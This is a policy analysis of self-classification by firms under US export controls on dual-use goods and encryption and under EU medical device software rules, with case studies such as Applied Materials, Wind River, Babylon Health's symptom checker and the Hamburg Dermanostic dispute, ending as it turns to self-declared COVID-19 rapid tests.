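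Applied Materials most likely started from the answer it needed and then found a theory to support it. Its specialists may well have believed the theory. This kind of motivated reasoning falls between honest error and strategic under-classification, and it is probably more common than outright cheating in firms that employ capable lawyers. BIS could penalise the unlicensed shipments whatever the specialists believed.

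### Signs of intent

In all four cases, the firm's error or misstatement favoured the firm. This is weaker evidence of self-serving classification than it seems, because over-classification breaks no rule. If a firm makes honest mistakes in both directions, its published record will contain only the ones that helped it. To tell an unlucky firm from a self-serving one, someone would have to check whether the errors across its whole catalogue mostly favoured it.

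A change of method at a convenient moment is better evidence of a self-serving reading. FLIR had used its faulty valuations for years and across many products, but its collaboration fee replaced an earlier arrangement on a single product. Applied Materials changed its production process for a single customer that it could no longer freely supply. An honest misreading of a rule should affect every product and customer the rule covers, so an error that appears only where the correct reading would be expensive is probably not a simple misreading.

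Misstating facts is stronger evidence of a self-serving reading than misinterpreting a rule. Photonics could have been wrong about the technical entry for its lasers, but it knew where it was sending them. FLIR likewise knew about its own drone plans, though it could have been wrong about which regime covered its sensor.

The evidence also depends on how many documents BIS obtains and chooses to publish. The Applied Materials case includes quotations from internal emails that the company produced during the investigation, while the letter to Photonics includes none. The laser maker may therefore seem careless, and the equipment maker calculating, partly because of the files BIS had.

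### What self-disclosure was worth

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In February 2026 the fixed sum was $374,474, or $377,700 for violations before 13 August 2018. BIS can also revoke licences and bar a firm from exporting. It banned Applied Materials from exporting for three years, but suspended the ban on condition that the company pays its penalty on time and completes two internal audits.

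The maximums below use the fixed sums of the time, except for Applied Materials, where the value of the trade is known.

| Case | Violations | Self-disclosed | Penalty | Civil maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photonics (2021) | 5 | Not mentioned | $350,000 | At least $1.56 million |
| Teledyne FLIR (2026) | 19 | At least 17 | $1 million | At least $7.1 million |
| FLIR Systems (2021) | 2 | Yes, years later | $307,922 | At least $0.62 million |
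| Applied Materials (2026) | 56 | Not mentioned | $252.5 million | $252.5 million |

The true maximum for Photonics was probably higher. Its largest shipment contained 16 lasers, so the limit of twice the value would have applied if each laser cost more than about $9,700.

These four cases cannot isolate the effect of disclosure on penalties, because the offences differ too much in seriousness. Teledyne FLIR, which disclosed, paid at most 14 percent of its maximum penalty, while Applied Materials, which did not, paid its full maximum. But Photonics apparently disclosed nothing and paid at most 22 percent, and FLIR Systems did disclose and may have paid about half. BIS brought two charges against FLIR Systems, and the penalty equals the fixed maximum for one violation before an inflation adjustment in January 2021. BIS may have halved the penalty because of the disclosure, but it did not explain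 the sum.

BIS was more explicit about the penalty for TE Connectivity, an electronics maker that settled in 2024 over shipments to Chinese groups on the Entity List. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fines US Business for Illegal Exports to Chinese Research Groups* (2024) reports that the agency's top enforcement official called the penalty a "significant reduction" from the maximum and attributed the reduction to the firm's disclosure and cooperation.

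BIS rewrote its penalty guidelines a month later. Under the earlier guidelines, a firm that disclosed a non-egregious violation paid at most $125,000, even on a $100 million transaction. BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) abolished that cap. It also removed the published percentage discounts, such as up to 25 percent for a first offence, because firms had come to treat them as an entitlement. Disclosure still lowers the penalty, but firms can no longer calculate the reduction before deciding whether to report.

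The same rule made it riskier for a firm to stay silent about a significant violation it had found. The firm used to lose only the discount for disclosing, but BIS now treats a deliberate decision not to disclose as an aggravating factor, which can raise the penalty. The process for minor or technical violations became easier. Firms can send a short report each quarter, and BIS generally responds within 60 days with a warning letter or no action.

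These incentives affect only firms that know they have broken the rules. FLIR learned of its valuation errors by reviewing its classifications, about five years or more after the practice began. A firm that never does such a review cannot deliberately hide the errors it would have found. The 2024 rule might even make some firms more reluctant to look, because a firm that finds a significant violation must now report it or risk a higher penalty.

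### Penalty totals for 2024 and 2025

BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 shows a steep rise in penalties.

| Calendar year | Administrative penalties | Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | $6 million | $16 million |
| 2025 | $108 million | $216 million | $324 million |

A few cases account for most of the increase, which BIS presents as the result of tougher enforcement. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, paid $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties. Penalties in the other cases came to about $13 million, not much more than the total for 2024. Cadence also paid a criminal fine of $78 million, and one defendant in an aircraft fraud case forfeited $70 million. Those two sums make up more than two-thirds of the criminal total.

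The penalty totals don't show how often exporters misclassify products, because some penalties are for other violations. BIS penalised Cadence for supplying buyers on the Entity List, and the Indium Corporation paid $180,000 for sending about $97,000 worth of EAR99 solder to Russia without a licence. Penalties also don't closely track the value of the trade. Indium's was almost twice the value of its solder, while the chipmaker GlobalFoundries paid $500,000 over silicon wafers worth $17.1 million, about 3 percent of their value.

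BIS completed 53 administrative actions and sent 455 warning letters in fiscal 2025, but it does not report how many involved a wrong classification. It also carried out 1,840 end-use checks, nearly all after shipment. Those checks mainly show where goods ended up and who is using them, so they could easily miss a product that reached its declared buyer under the wrong ECCN.

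## US encryption rules that match the check to the product

Asking BIS for a ruling is optional for most dual-use products, but the rules for encryption are stricter. Firms may classify many encryption products themselves, but they must list some of these in an annual report. They must submit the most sensitive encryption products to BIS before selling them widely.

Most software that stores or sends private data contains encryption, so the rules apply to many firms that don't think they sell anything sensitive. The US government controls encryption partly because it can protect the messages of foreign armies and spies. Firms send their submissions to BIS and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

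### An app, a gateway and a toolkit

The rules are in BIS's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*. License Exception ENC is a standing permission to export encryption products without applying for a licence for each sale, except to a few heavily sanctioned countries.

Suppose a small American firm sells a note-taking app that encrypts notes with a standard algorithm. The app is a "mass market" product, which roughly means anyone can buy it and install it without much help. The firm does its own classification, under ECCN 5D992, and can sell the app abroad immediately. It files no report, though it must keep records that BIS can ask to see. If the app instead used a secret algorithm the firm had invented, the firm would have to submit the app to BIS.

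A second firm makes a gateway that encrypts traffic between a company's offices, and sells it only to businesses. If the gateway encrypts less than 250 megabits per second and has no other sensitive feature, the firm classifies it under 5A002, exports it immediately and lists it in an annual report.

At 250 megabits or more, the firm must send BIS a classification request with technical details. It can then ship at once to customers in a list of mostly allied countries. It can use the exception elsewhere after 30 days if BIS has not objected, though BIS can pause that period by putting the request on hold. The firm must also report its sales twice a year. According to BIS's *When a license is required*, it still needs a licence to supply "more sensitive" government customers outside the listed countries.

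A third firm sells a toolkit of encryption functions that other developers build into their products. Unless the toolkit is a mass-market product, the firm must submit it to BIS for review and wait the same 30 days. After that, it can usually sell the toolkit to any customer outside the sanctioned countries, without sales reports. The review also affects products built with the toolkit, because foreign companies can re-export them without asking BIS again, as long as they leave the encryption unchanged.

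| Product | Before wider export | What BIS receives | What BIS does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-market app | Firm classifies it | Nothing | Whether the firm checked the rules |
| Gateway below 250 megabits | Firm classifies it | One row in an annual report | Speed, algorithm, buyers |
| Gateway at 250 megabits or more | Request and 30-day wait | Technical details, sales reports | Some customers who buy through resellers |
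| Toolkit | Request and 30-day wait | Technical details | Most buyers and what they build |

The 250-megabit limit is about as easy to check as a camera's frame rate, but "mass market" is a looser test. A firm that wrongly classifies a business product as mass market may file no report.

### Twelve columns

The annual report is a spreadsheet, and BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 742* prescribes its twelve columns. Six describe the company, including its address and whether it uses foreign encryption components. The other six give the product's name, model number, manufacturer, ECCN, authorisation type and product type. The firm picks the product type from a list of 49.

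The report has no column for the algorithm, key length, speed, buyer or destination. If a firm wrongly treated a 400-megabit gateway as one it could classify alone, it would enter "5A002", "ENC" and "Gateway", the same entries it would make for a 200-megabit model. An official could not find the error from the report alone. The product type might sometimes give an official reason to suspect an error, because the 49 options include penetration testing, and firms must submit tools that can attack networks to BIS for review.

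BIS also may not hear of a product until almost 13 months after its first export, because the report covers a calendar year and is due on 1 February of the following year. Each product is reported only once.

BIS introduced these reports in 2010. According to its *Commercial Encryption Items under Commerce Jurisdiction* (2010), a filing to the White House budget office, it kept the encryption reports and notices it already received in an email inbox, unsorted. BIS did not review them or use them in licensing, so it did not audit whether exporters complied with the reporting rules. The NSA did read them, mainly to learn what encryption products could do.

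That was before the first annual reports came in, and BIS may since have changed its practice. A later BIS filing, *License Exceptions and Exclusions* (2019), states that BIS and other agencies use such information to monitor whether exporters use the exceptions properly. But the statement covers many kinds of report, including those on red cedar and chemical samples, and gives no example of an encryption error caught this way.

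The report could prevent some errors even if nobody reads it, because someone at the firm has to go through the catalogue once a year, choose a code for each new product and put a name on the result. But this helps only if the firm knows it has to file.

### Software firms that don't know they export

In its 2010 filing, BIS cited "anecdotal evidence" that many small businesses did not comply with the encryption rules because they were unaware of them. It added that these businesses' products could contain encryption as capable as that of large companies.

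Online delivery is one reason. The law firm Thompson Hine reminded its clients in *Encryption Exports* that apps and software count as exports if people abroad can download them. Posting controlled encryption software on a website that foreigners can reach is itself an export, unless the company takes adequate steps to prevent unauthorised transfers. Customs officers have no package to inspect when a US developer uploads an app, and the developer may never deal with a freight forwarder or fill in a customs form, either of which might have prompted a question about the app's ECCN.

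A firm that sells accounting software may regard its built-in encryption as a component that somebody else wrote. An exporter may rely on the producer's classification of a product it resells, but a developer who builds an encryption library into a new program has to classify that program too. The developer may well not owe a report, but can only learn this by checking.

The exemptions are also easy to misread. BIS's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021), a rule updating the control list, widened an exemption for products whose only encryption serves a personal area network, such as the Bluetooth link between a phone and headphones. It added a note excluding local area networks, because the old definition could have covered some short-range ones. A firm that treated Wi-Fi like Bluetooth would therefore be relying on the wrong exemption.

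Classifications can also go out of date. If a software update raises a gateway's encrypted speed from 200 to 300 megabits per second, the maker has to submit the gateway to BIS. Most updates don't require a submission, so someone has to notice the ones that do. Ordinary patches and new releases of a product that BIS has already classified, for example, need no new request.

All this fits the Japanese figures, in which missing classifications outnumbered wrong ones. But for American software firms the only evidence is warnings and anecdotes, and law firms that sell compliance advice have some interest in giving warnings. Nobody seems to have sampled apps and checked how many developers had classified them.

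### Less review, then less reporting

BIS used to review many more products. Its *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002* records nearly 1,200 requests for technical review that year, covering more than 2,000 encryption products and components. Until 2010, firms had to wait 30 days for a review even of less sensitive products, then report their sales twice a year. BIS's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) replaced these requirements with online company registration, immediate permission to export and the annual report. President Obama had promised to cut the review from 30 days to 30 minutes, and argued that the delay put American companies at a disadvantage to foreign competitors.

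BIS expected the number of encryption products it had to classify to fall by half, to 1,163 a year. It also expected more but shorter reports and notices, with the number rising from 940 to 1,756 a year and the time firms spent on them falling from 8,909 hours to 3,243. In 2016 BIS also dropped the registration requirement, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Updates EAR to Implement Wassenaar Changes to Encryption Controls and Others*.

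The 2021 rule went further and made three changes for mass-market products:

- Firms no longer had to list most finished products, such as the note-taking app, in the annual report.
- Chips and certain other components moved from BIS review to self-classification with an annual report.
- Stand-alone toolkits moved from BIS review to self-classification without a report.

Companies still had to submit products with non-standard encryption to BIS, and the rules for products outside the mass market did not change. BIS expected most encryption libraries to still need review, because a component whose main function is security does not qualify as mass market.

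BIS explained that it wanted to reduce the burden on exporters while still meeting national security and foreign policy objectives. It estimated that the number of self-classification reports would fall by 60 percent. Mass-market products made up the whole of 75 percent of the reports, and BIS estimated that 80 percent of the products in those reports used standards-based encryption:

0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60

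Taken literally, the estimate suggests that the remaining 20 percent of products did not belong in these reports, because firms already had to submit mass-market products with non-standard encryption to BIS and don't need to report products that BIS has classified. The reasons may be innocent. Some products may have used published algorithms that no standards body had adopted, which BIS does not count as non-standard, and some firms may have reported products they didn't need to. BIS did not explain the figure, so it can't serve as an error rate, but it was worth investigating before BIS abolished most of the reports.

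### Wind River: the right code, the wrong customers

The best-known penalty over encryption exports came in October 2014. Wind River Systems, an Intel subsidiary that made operating systems for embedded devices, agreed to pay $750,000 over 55 exports between 2008 and 2011. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Wind River Systems, Inc* (2014), 51 of them, worth $2.98 million, went to government customers in China, Hong Kong, Russia, Israel, South Africa and South Korea. The other four, worth $27,759, went to Chinese organisations on the Entity List. Wind River neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

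Wind River's error was probably about its customers rather than its classification. BIS put the software under 5D002 and charged the company with exporting it without licences. Export Law Blog found that Wind River also classified the products as 5D002 and "ENC restricted", a label for products that need a licence for most foreign government customers. The blog looked this up after the settlement, so Wind River could have corrected an earlier mistake by then. But BIS's *Intel Subsidiary Agrees to $750,000 Penalty for Unauthorized Encryption Exports* (2014) also suggests that the problem was the customers, because in it the agency's head of enforcement reminded companies to check that their customers are eligible when they use licence exceptions.

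Wind River disclosed the exports itself in April 2012, about four years after the first one. Firms have to report sales of restricted products twice a year, with the names of direct buyers, so BIS may already have had the names of some of these government customers. The settlement papers don't mention any sales reports, and Wind River may not have filed them.

The penalty was less than 6 percent of the maximum, which was at least $13.75 million, but the law firm Goodwin, in *Software Companies Now on Notice That Encryption Exports May Be Treated More Seriously* (2014), called it a "sharp departure" from BIS's earlier practice. The Register (2014) reported that BIS had previously only warned firms that disclosed such exports, and quoted Goodwin as believing that earlier penalties for unlicensed encryption software had all also involved heavily sanctioned countries. A lack of penalties before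 2014 is therefore poor evidence that software firms were following the rules.

### No count and no evaluation

BIS does not appear to have published a count of the self-classification reports it receives, or of the entries it has corrected. Its filings use a figure of 750 reports a year, but that began as a forecast in 2010, before any firm had filed one. BIS evidently had not updated its numbers by 2019. That year's filing repeats the 750 figure, along with the same 1,031 hours of work for exporters and the same $59,200 annual cost to the government for all encryption reports and notices. It also includes 366 company registrations a year, although BIS had abolished them three years earlier.

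No published evaluation seems to show whether the tiers or the reports reduced classification errors. They very probably reduced paperwork, but the hours saved are BIS forecasts and don't measure how many products firms put in the wrong tier.

The tiers arguably help with the most sensitive products. Experts see the technical details of a fast gateway or a toolkit before most foreign customers can buy it, and they have more time for each one if they don't also have to review note-taking apps. But the experts still depend on the firm's description, as officials did with FLIR's sensor. The firm also has to recognise that its product needs a review, and in the case of the fast gateway, the firm itself measures the speed.

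The case is much weaker for products that firms classify alone. The annual report contains too little information to reveal most errors, and since 2021 a missing report has been even harder to interpret. A firm may not have filed because its product is an ordinary mass-market app, because BIS has already classified it, or because the firm has never heard of the rules.

BIS could check the accuracy of self-classifications fairly cheaply. It can already demand technical information about an encryption product at any time and suspend the firm's use of the license exception if the firm doesn't answer within 14 days, or 28 with an extension. It could draw a few hundred products at random from the annual reports, ask for their specifications and classify them independently. It would need a second sample, from app stores, to reach the mass-market products and the firms that have never filed anything.

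## Medical software sold in Europe's lowest risk class

Under the older EU directive, manufacturers could self-declare most medical software as Class I. The EU adopted a stricter rule for software in 2017, but manufacturers still put new medical apps in Class I. Regulators, lawyers and courts disagree about which apps belong there.

### Rules written for machines

The 1993 Medical Devices Directive treated stand-alone software (software that isn't part of another device) as an "active device", the category for equipment that needs a power source. BfArM's *Differentiation and classification*, a guide from Germany's federal device regulator, sets out the directive's main rules for such devices. Rule 9 covered equipment that treats patients by delivering energy to them or exchanging energy with them. Rule 10 covered diagnostic equipment that, for example, sends energy into the body or monitors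 vital processes such as the heartbeat. Rule 12 put all other active devices in Class I.

A phone app that helps a doctor choose a drug neither delivers energy to a patient nor monitors a heartbeat, so it fell under Rule 12, which put it in Class I. BfArM concluded that medical apps would mostly be in this class, although an app for monitoring heart function could reach Class IIa or IIb, and software that controlled another device took that device's class. For most software, Class I was a residual category, like EAR99 for American exports, and nobody had to judge that a product's risk was low. A manufacturer could therefore apply the directive correctly and still self-declare an app whose mistakes might kill someone.

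### Rule 11

The Medical Device Regulation replaced the directive and has applied in full since May 2021. Its Rule 11 puts software in Class IIa if the manufacturer intends it to provide "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes". The software moves up to Class IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or seriously harm someone's health, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is Class IIa, or Class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is Class I.

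Three imaginary apps, all of which could probably have been Class I under the directive, now end up far apart.

| App | Class under Rule 11 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates fertile days for a woman who wants to conceive | I | It informs no decision about diagnosis or treatment |
| Ranks possible treatments for a doctor, using the patient's history and scans | IIa or III | The doctor uses the ranking to choose a treatment |
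| Calculates doses of a highly toxic drug | III | A wrong dose could kill |

The app that ranks treatments has two possible classes because the official guidance is milder than the rule. Keutzer and Simonsson point out that a bad ranking could also lead to a patient's death, so a literal reading of the rule suggests Class III, while the guidance suggests IIa. The guidance comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states, and isn't binding. The group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the rule means.

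The MDCG guidance is strict at the lower end. It draws on an international scheme that assigns software to one of four risk levels, based on the seriousness of the patient's condition and the influence of the software's output on the medical decision. Each factor has three grades, giving nine combinations. *mHealth application as a class I medical device* (Elunurm, 2023), a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, compares the two systems. The international scheme gives its lowest level to three of the nine combinations, including software that only informs the treatment of a non-serious condition. MDCG puts all three in Class IIa, together with the three combinations one level up. Elunurm found no official explanation for why no combination is placed in Class I.

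### What the manufacturer says the software is for

The regulation defines a device's intended purpose by what the manufacturer writes on the label and in the instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. MDCG notes that the risk of harm to patients does not affect whether software counts as a medical device.

BfArM gives the example of a program for hospital scans. If the manufacturer says the program only stores and archives images, it is probably not a medical device. If the manufacturer says doctors can make a diagnosis with it, it probably is one, and under Rule 11 it would usually need a notified body. Doctors might use the program in the same way in both cases.

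A disclaimer alone doesn't change the classification. BfArM disregards an app store notice that reads "This is not a medical device" if the instructions or advertising imply a medical purpose. A manufacturer that wants the lower category therefore has to limit its marketing claims too, and may lose customers as a result. But an authority will notice excessive claims only if it reads the advertising.

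A manufacturer can legitimately narrow a product's stated purpose if the narrower purpose matches how people will use it, much as it can legitimately sell a 9 hertz camera. Narrowing becomes strategic under-classification when the manufacturer expects doctors or patients to rely on the software for diagnosis but leaves that out of the description. To prove this, the authorities need evidence of what the manufacturer expected, which is harder to get than a camera's frame rate.

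British regulators have the same difficulty with AI tools that listen to consultations and write notes. The Royal College of Physicians criticised official guidance that leaves tools that only record or transcribe outside device regulation. Doctors may base a diagnosis or treatment on AI summaries, and the college warned that similar products could face different rules depending on how companies market them. TORTUS has declared its note-taking tool, which uses a large language model, a Class I device, according to the *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* from a British regulatory workshop.

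### Babylon's symptom checker

Babylon Health, a London company, offered a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms, suggested possible causes and advised them what to do, such as seeing a doctor or going to hospital. National Health Service (NHS) patients could use it from 2017 through Babylon's digital GP practice. In February 2020, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK device regulator, confirmed that the chatbot was a Class I device (BMJ, *Row over Babylon’s chatbot shows lack of regulation*, 2020). According to MedCity News (2021), companies had to register such software in the UK, but there was no approval process.

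David Watkins, a cancer specialist at a London hospital, tested the chatbot by posing as patients. One was a 67-year-old man who smoked 20 cigarettes a day and had pain in the centre of his chest while resting. The chatbot suggested gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, and did not mention a possible heart problem. Watkins told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that he had first raised concerns in 2017. In May 2018 he asked for a meeting with Babylon and the regulators, and in February 2019 he contacted the MHRA again. He posted videos of his tests under a pseudonym until February 2020, when he gave his name at a debate at the Royal Society of Medicine.

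Babylon called Watkins a "troll" and said he had run about 2,400 tests and found fewer than 100 results that worried him. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Regulator reveals ‘concerns’ over Babylon’s ‘chatbot’* (2021), the company accepted that 20 of the tests had revealed genuine errors. That is 0.8 percent of the tests, but it isn't a useful error rate because Watkins was looking for dangerous failures rather than testing ordinary use, and Babylon itself decided which results counted as errors.

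The MHRA met Watkins in October 2020 and replied to him in a letter dated 4 December. Lintern (2021), in *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app*, quotes the agency's clinical director for devices: "Your concerns are all valid and ones that we share." The agency added that several of the issues fell outside its remit and that it could not discuss any particular investigation because of confidentiality. The stricter EU rules, which would have moved many apps out of Class I, never took effect in Great Britain because the UK had left the EU. Babylon responded that the regulator had imposed no penalty and that the company was applying for European certification anyway.

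In *Freedom of Information request about Babylon Health correspondence (FOI 21/248)* (2021), the MHRA refused to release what doctors had written to it about the company, saying it is not allowed to share information about investigations or named manufacturers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the MHRA ever re-examined Babylon's choice of Class I.

Class I may have been the correct choice. *Appendix 1* of the UK's software guidance puts symptom checkers in Class I unless they "allow direct diagnosis", which makes them Class IIa. Software allows direct diagnosis if it makes the diagnosis itself, if it supplies the decisive information, or if the manufacturer claims that it can do or support a clinician's diagnostic work. For products aimed at the public, an indicative diagnosis "may be enough". Babylon's chatbot suggested causes to members of the public, so there was an argument for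 IIa, but the word "may" left the class open to interpretation. The appendix is undated, so Babylon may not have had this version. Watkins had also complained to the regulator about Babylon's promotional material, which could have mattered because claims alone can raise the class.

In February 2020, when Babylon still expected the EU rules to apply, it said it would be ready for Class IIa that year. The company evidently expected to move its symptom checker to a higher class because the rule was changing. The case therefore looks more like the result of a weak rule than the kind of classification error exporters make, and a perfect audit of Babylon's classification might have found nothing wrong even while the chatbot was missing heart attacks.

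*Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers*, a study of how symptom checkers handle heart attacks, found that most of the ones it tested were also Class I. All had terms of use stating that they were not designed to provide medical diagnosis, advice or treatment. The study called for an urgent reassessment of how regulators treat these tools.

### Class I apps under the new regulation

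Many commentators expected Rule 11 to leave almost no software in Class I. Elunurm searched EUDAMED, the EU's device database, for active Class I software that manufacturers had registered under the new regulation, and found 229 entries. After removing duplicates she had 99. She then checked the manufacturers' websites and dropped most of the remaining entries:

- 23 were on the market under the old directive, or were Class IIa according to the manufacturer's website.
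- 21 had no identifiable intended purpose.
- 11 were clearly not medical devices, such as video-call services.
- 5 belonged under the separate rules for laboratory diagnostics.

She analysed the remaining 38. (The exclusions as listed leave 39.)

Elunurm does not separate the old-directive products from the Class IIa ones, and a manufacturer may have moved a product to IIa after registering it, so the 23 percent cannot be read as the share of manufacturers that chose too low a class. Registration was still voluntary in most countries, so the entries were not a random sample. For the 38 apps she kept, Elunurm took the manufacturer's class as evidence of market practice and did not judge whether it was right. The 11 products that were not devices are a rare example of over-classification, though that finding rests on one person's reading of the public descriptions.

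Most of the 38 apps were for patients only. They typically helped people cope with mental, behavioural or neurological conditions, often through exercises or digital cognitive behavioural therapy. Their makers can argue that these apps treat patients without supplying information for anyone's medical decisions, and therefore fall under "all other software". Oddly, this means an app that delivers therapy for depression may be Class I, while one that passes a questionnaire to a doctor may be IIa.

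Some stated purposes are harder to reconcile with Class I. One diabetes app in Elunurm's examples was meant to help users and specialists take "quick and informed decisions about the therapy", which is very close to the wording of Rule 11. Another app links users' symptoms to possible diseases but warns them not to use it for self-diagnosis. Babylon had expected its own symptom checker to leave Class I under Rule 11.

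OpenRegulatory's *The MDR Class I Software Situation* lists 23 Class I software products on the market under the new regulation, including apps for depression, alcohol addiction and heart failure. The consultancy, which sells compliance help to start-ups, calls the situation "a complete train wreck". It repeats anecdotes of inspectors contradicting each other, but advises readers not to rely on them. One inspector reportedly said that an app mainly for patients is Class I, and another that software for treating depression is at least Class IIa, although an app for depression was on the market as Class I. Conflicting answers would not be surprising, because in Germany the individual states supervise device makers and BfArM keeps no list of how manufacturers have classified their products.

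OpenRegulatory knew of only one product that had moved from Class I to Class IIa under the new regulation, an app for dizziness. It did not know whether an authority had objected or the manufacturer had added features.

OpenRegulatory writes that manufacturers learn whether they chose the right class only when an authority inspects them, but in Germany they can also apply to BfArM for a decision. As with a BIS ruling, the applicant must first submit its own reasoned assessment. State authorities and notified bodies can apply too. A manufacturer that wants to stay in Class I has a reason not to apply, because the decision might delay it by a year.

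### The Hamburg case

In the best-known German dispute over Class I software, OnlineDoctor asked the Hamburg courts for an interim order to stop its competitor Dermanostic's app. Both companies offer skin consultations by app. Dermanostic's patients chose a type of skin problem, sent photographs and filled in a medical questionnaire. A dermatologist later replied with a diagnosis and, if necessary, suggested treatment and a prescription. Dermanostic had put the app in Class I and declared its conformity without a notified body.

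The dispute was about the meaning of "provide" in Rule 11. According to CMS's *OLG Hamburg zum Inverkehrbringen medizinischer Software*, Dermanostic argued that its app only transmitted information and did not analyse or assess it. The Regional Court in Hamburg agreed in January 2024 that the app did not have to be in Class IIa or above. The Higher Regional Court reversed that decision on 20 June 2024.

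The appeal judges refused to distinguish between simply passing on information and providing it in some fuller sense, because that would make the rule uncertain. Doctors used what the app sent them to make diagnoses, and usually had no other information. The judges also thought that Rule 11 did not have to be limited to software that makes diagnoses itself, because a different rule already covers such software. Finally, they noted that the patient's answers to the questionnaire determined which questions came next, so the app influenced what the doctor learned. If a patient mistook a dangerous mole for a harmless rash, the app might ask the wrong follow-up questions.

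A lower court had accepted Dermanostic's reading, so it can hardly have been absurd, and the published accounts don't show that the company knew the reading was wrong. The company benefited from it, but that is weak evidence of intent, as it was for the American exporters.

The appeal court hardly examined whether the app was a medical device, because both companies accepted that it was. CMS suspects that Dermanostic wanted device status to help it win insurers' business. Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung (2024), a German digital health association, objected that the judges had left open whether the app was a device. It also argued that doctors already use paper questionnaires to make diagnoses, and that digital tools should make this easier, not harder.

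### Competitors as enforcers

German competition law lets a rival sue over a wrong classification without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. The reason, according to Taylor Wessing's *Zur Risikoklassifizierung von Gesundheitsapps* (2024), is that a company that wrongly declares its own device Class I avoids the time and expense of an assessment by a notified body, which gives it an advantage over competitors that pay for one. The court can order the company to stop selling immediately, which could be devastating if the app is its main product. CMS describes this as an unusually sharp weapon by international standards.

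A competitor also has advantages that an inspector lacks. It understands the product, reads the advertising, and has a reason to act when it loses business. But it picks its targets for commercial reasons, so it has little to gain from challenging a dangerous app in a market where it sells nothing, or a classification it uses itself.

DocCheck's *Derma-Rechtsstreit*, an opinion piece on a German medical site, reports that OnlineDoctor had declared an app similar to Dermanostic's as Class I in 2021, while the old directive still applied. Transitional rules allowed OnlineDoctor to keep selling that app while it sought a Class IIa certificate, but they did not protect Dermanostic. Both companies were competing for a contract with a large health insurer, Techniker Krankenkasse, and DocCheck suspected that OnlineDoctor was using the law to hold back a rival. Even if it was, that doesn't make Dermanostic's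 classification any more correct.

Later events illustrate how much the stated purpose matters. Dermanostic withdrew the original app and launched a version with a revised purpose and a fixed questionnaire. DocCheck reports that the company declared this version Class I too, describing its purpose as better patient management. *Unfair competition law consequences of inaccurate risk classification of medical devices* (Tietjen, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the court refused a request to enforce its ban because the two versions differed significantly. The court did not have to decide whether the new version was in the right class. By April 2025 Dermanostic had obtained a Class IIa certificate for its app.

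Dermanostic had changed the product as well as the wording. The ban applied to an app with a particular purpose and particular functions, so the company could keep operating by changing both, and OnlineDoctor would have had to challenge the new version separately. The lawsuit probably pushed Dermanostic towards outside assessment, or at least made it more urgent, since only a certificate would settle the dispute.

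### Too strict or too lenient

Manufacturers complain that Rule 11 forces harmless software through an expensive procedure. OpenRegulatory estimates that a notified body's audit delays a product by at least a year and costs a mid-five-figure sum, and says many start-ups give up or remove features to stay in Class I. Removing features may make an app safer but also less useful. Elunurm, who worked for a device manufacturer when she wrote her thesis, warns that heavy requirements could tempt companies to bypass the rules. She cites Pashkov and colleagues (2021), who found health apps in the big app stores that might count as medical devices but had not gone through any procedure, even self-declaration. If they do count, this is omitted classification, the most common failure in Japan's export figures.

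The complaint about unfair competition is stronger than the complaint about cost. If one company pays for an assessment and another sells an app with the same features under Class I, the careful company loses money and time while its customers may see no difference. Stricter rules make this worse unless somebody enforces them, because companies gain more by choosing the lower class when the higher one costs more.

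The rule's defenders can cite Babylon as an example. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*, a systematic review, found that these products pose considerable clinical risk and argued that regulators should approve them before sale, with help from independent experts. It also recommended that products in a higher class be monitored more closely once in use. The Hamburg judges also held that a narrow reading would undermine the regulation's aim of protecting patients.

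Risky software did reach the public without an outside check, but a notified body might not have caught the faults. An assessor who reads documents about testing could miss the same chest-pain case that the developer missed. To find out, someone would have to run the same test cases through comparable apps in Class I and Class IIa, much as laboratories have independently measured the performance of self-declared COVID-19 tests. A panel could also classify a random sample of Class I apps without knowing which class the manufacturers had chosen. The share it placed in a higher class would give a usable estimate of under-classification. The panel's members would probably disagree about some apps, and the extent of their disagreement would be worth publishing too.

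MDCG revised its software guidance in June 2025, but guidance cannot change the wording of Rule 11. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a change to the rule itself that would leave more software in the lower classes. The European Parliament and the member states must agree before the change becomes law, and until then the 2017 wording applies. If they do, some apps that now look under-classified would be in the right class without any change to the software.

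## Self-declared COVID-19 tests measured by an independent laboratory

Between September 2020 and April 2021, German laboratories ran 122 rapid COVID-19 tests on the same set of samples. The tests were already on sale in Europe, mostly based on the manufacturer's own declaration, and about one in five failed to meet the laboratories' minimum standard. Export settlements and disputes over software class don't provide comparable evidence, because nobody in those fields measured a large group of products in the same way.

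All 122 were antigen tests, which show a line when they detect the virus's proteins in a swab or saliva sample. A test's sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative.

### A new disease in the lowest tier

Until May 2022, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 98/79/EC* (1998) governed diagnostic tests in the EU. An annex listed the most sensitive products, such as HIV and hepatitis tests, and their makers needed a notified body. Makers could declare for themselves that most other products complied.

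The lists named particular diseases, so the EU had to add each new one. The European Commission's *Commission Directive 2011/100/EU* (2011) added variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, the human form of mad cow disease. COVID-19 was on neither list. The maker of a test for professional use could therefore self-certify it as a "low-risk" product, according to *Rapid Antigen Tests for SARS-CoV-2* (2021) from the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, the German federal agency that led the comparison.

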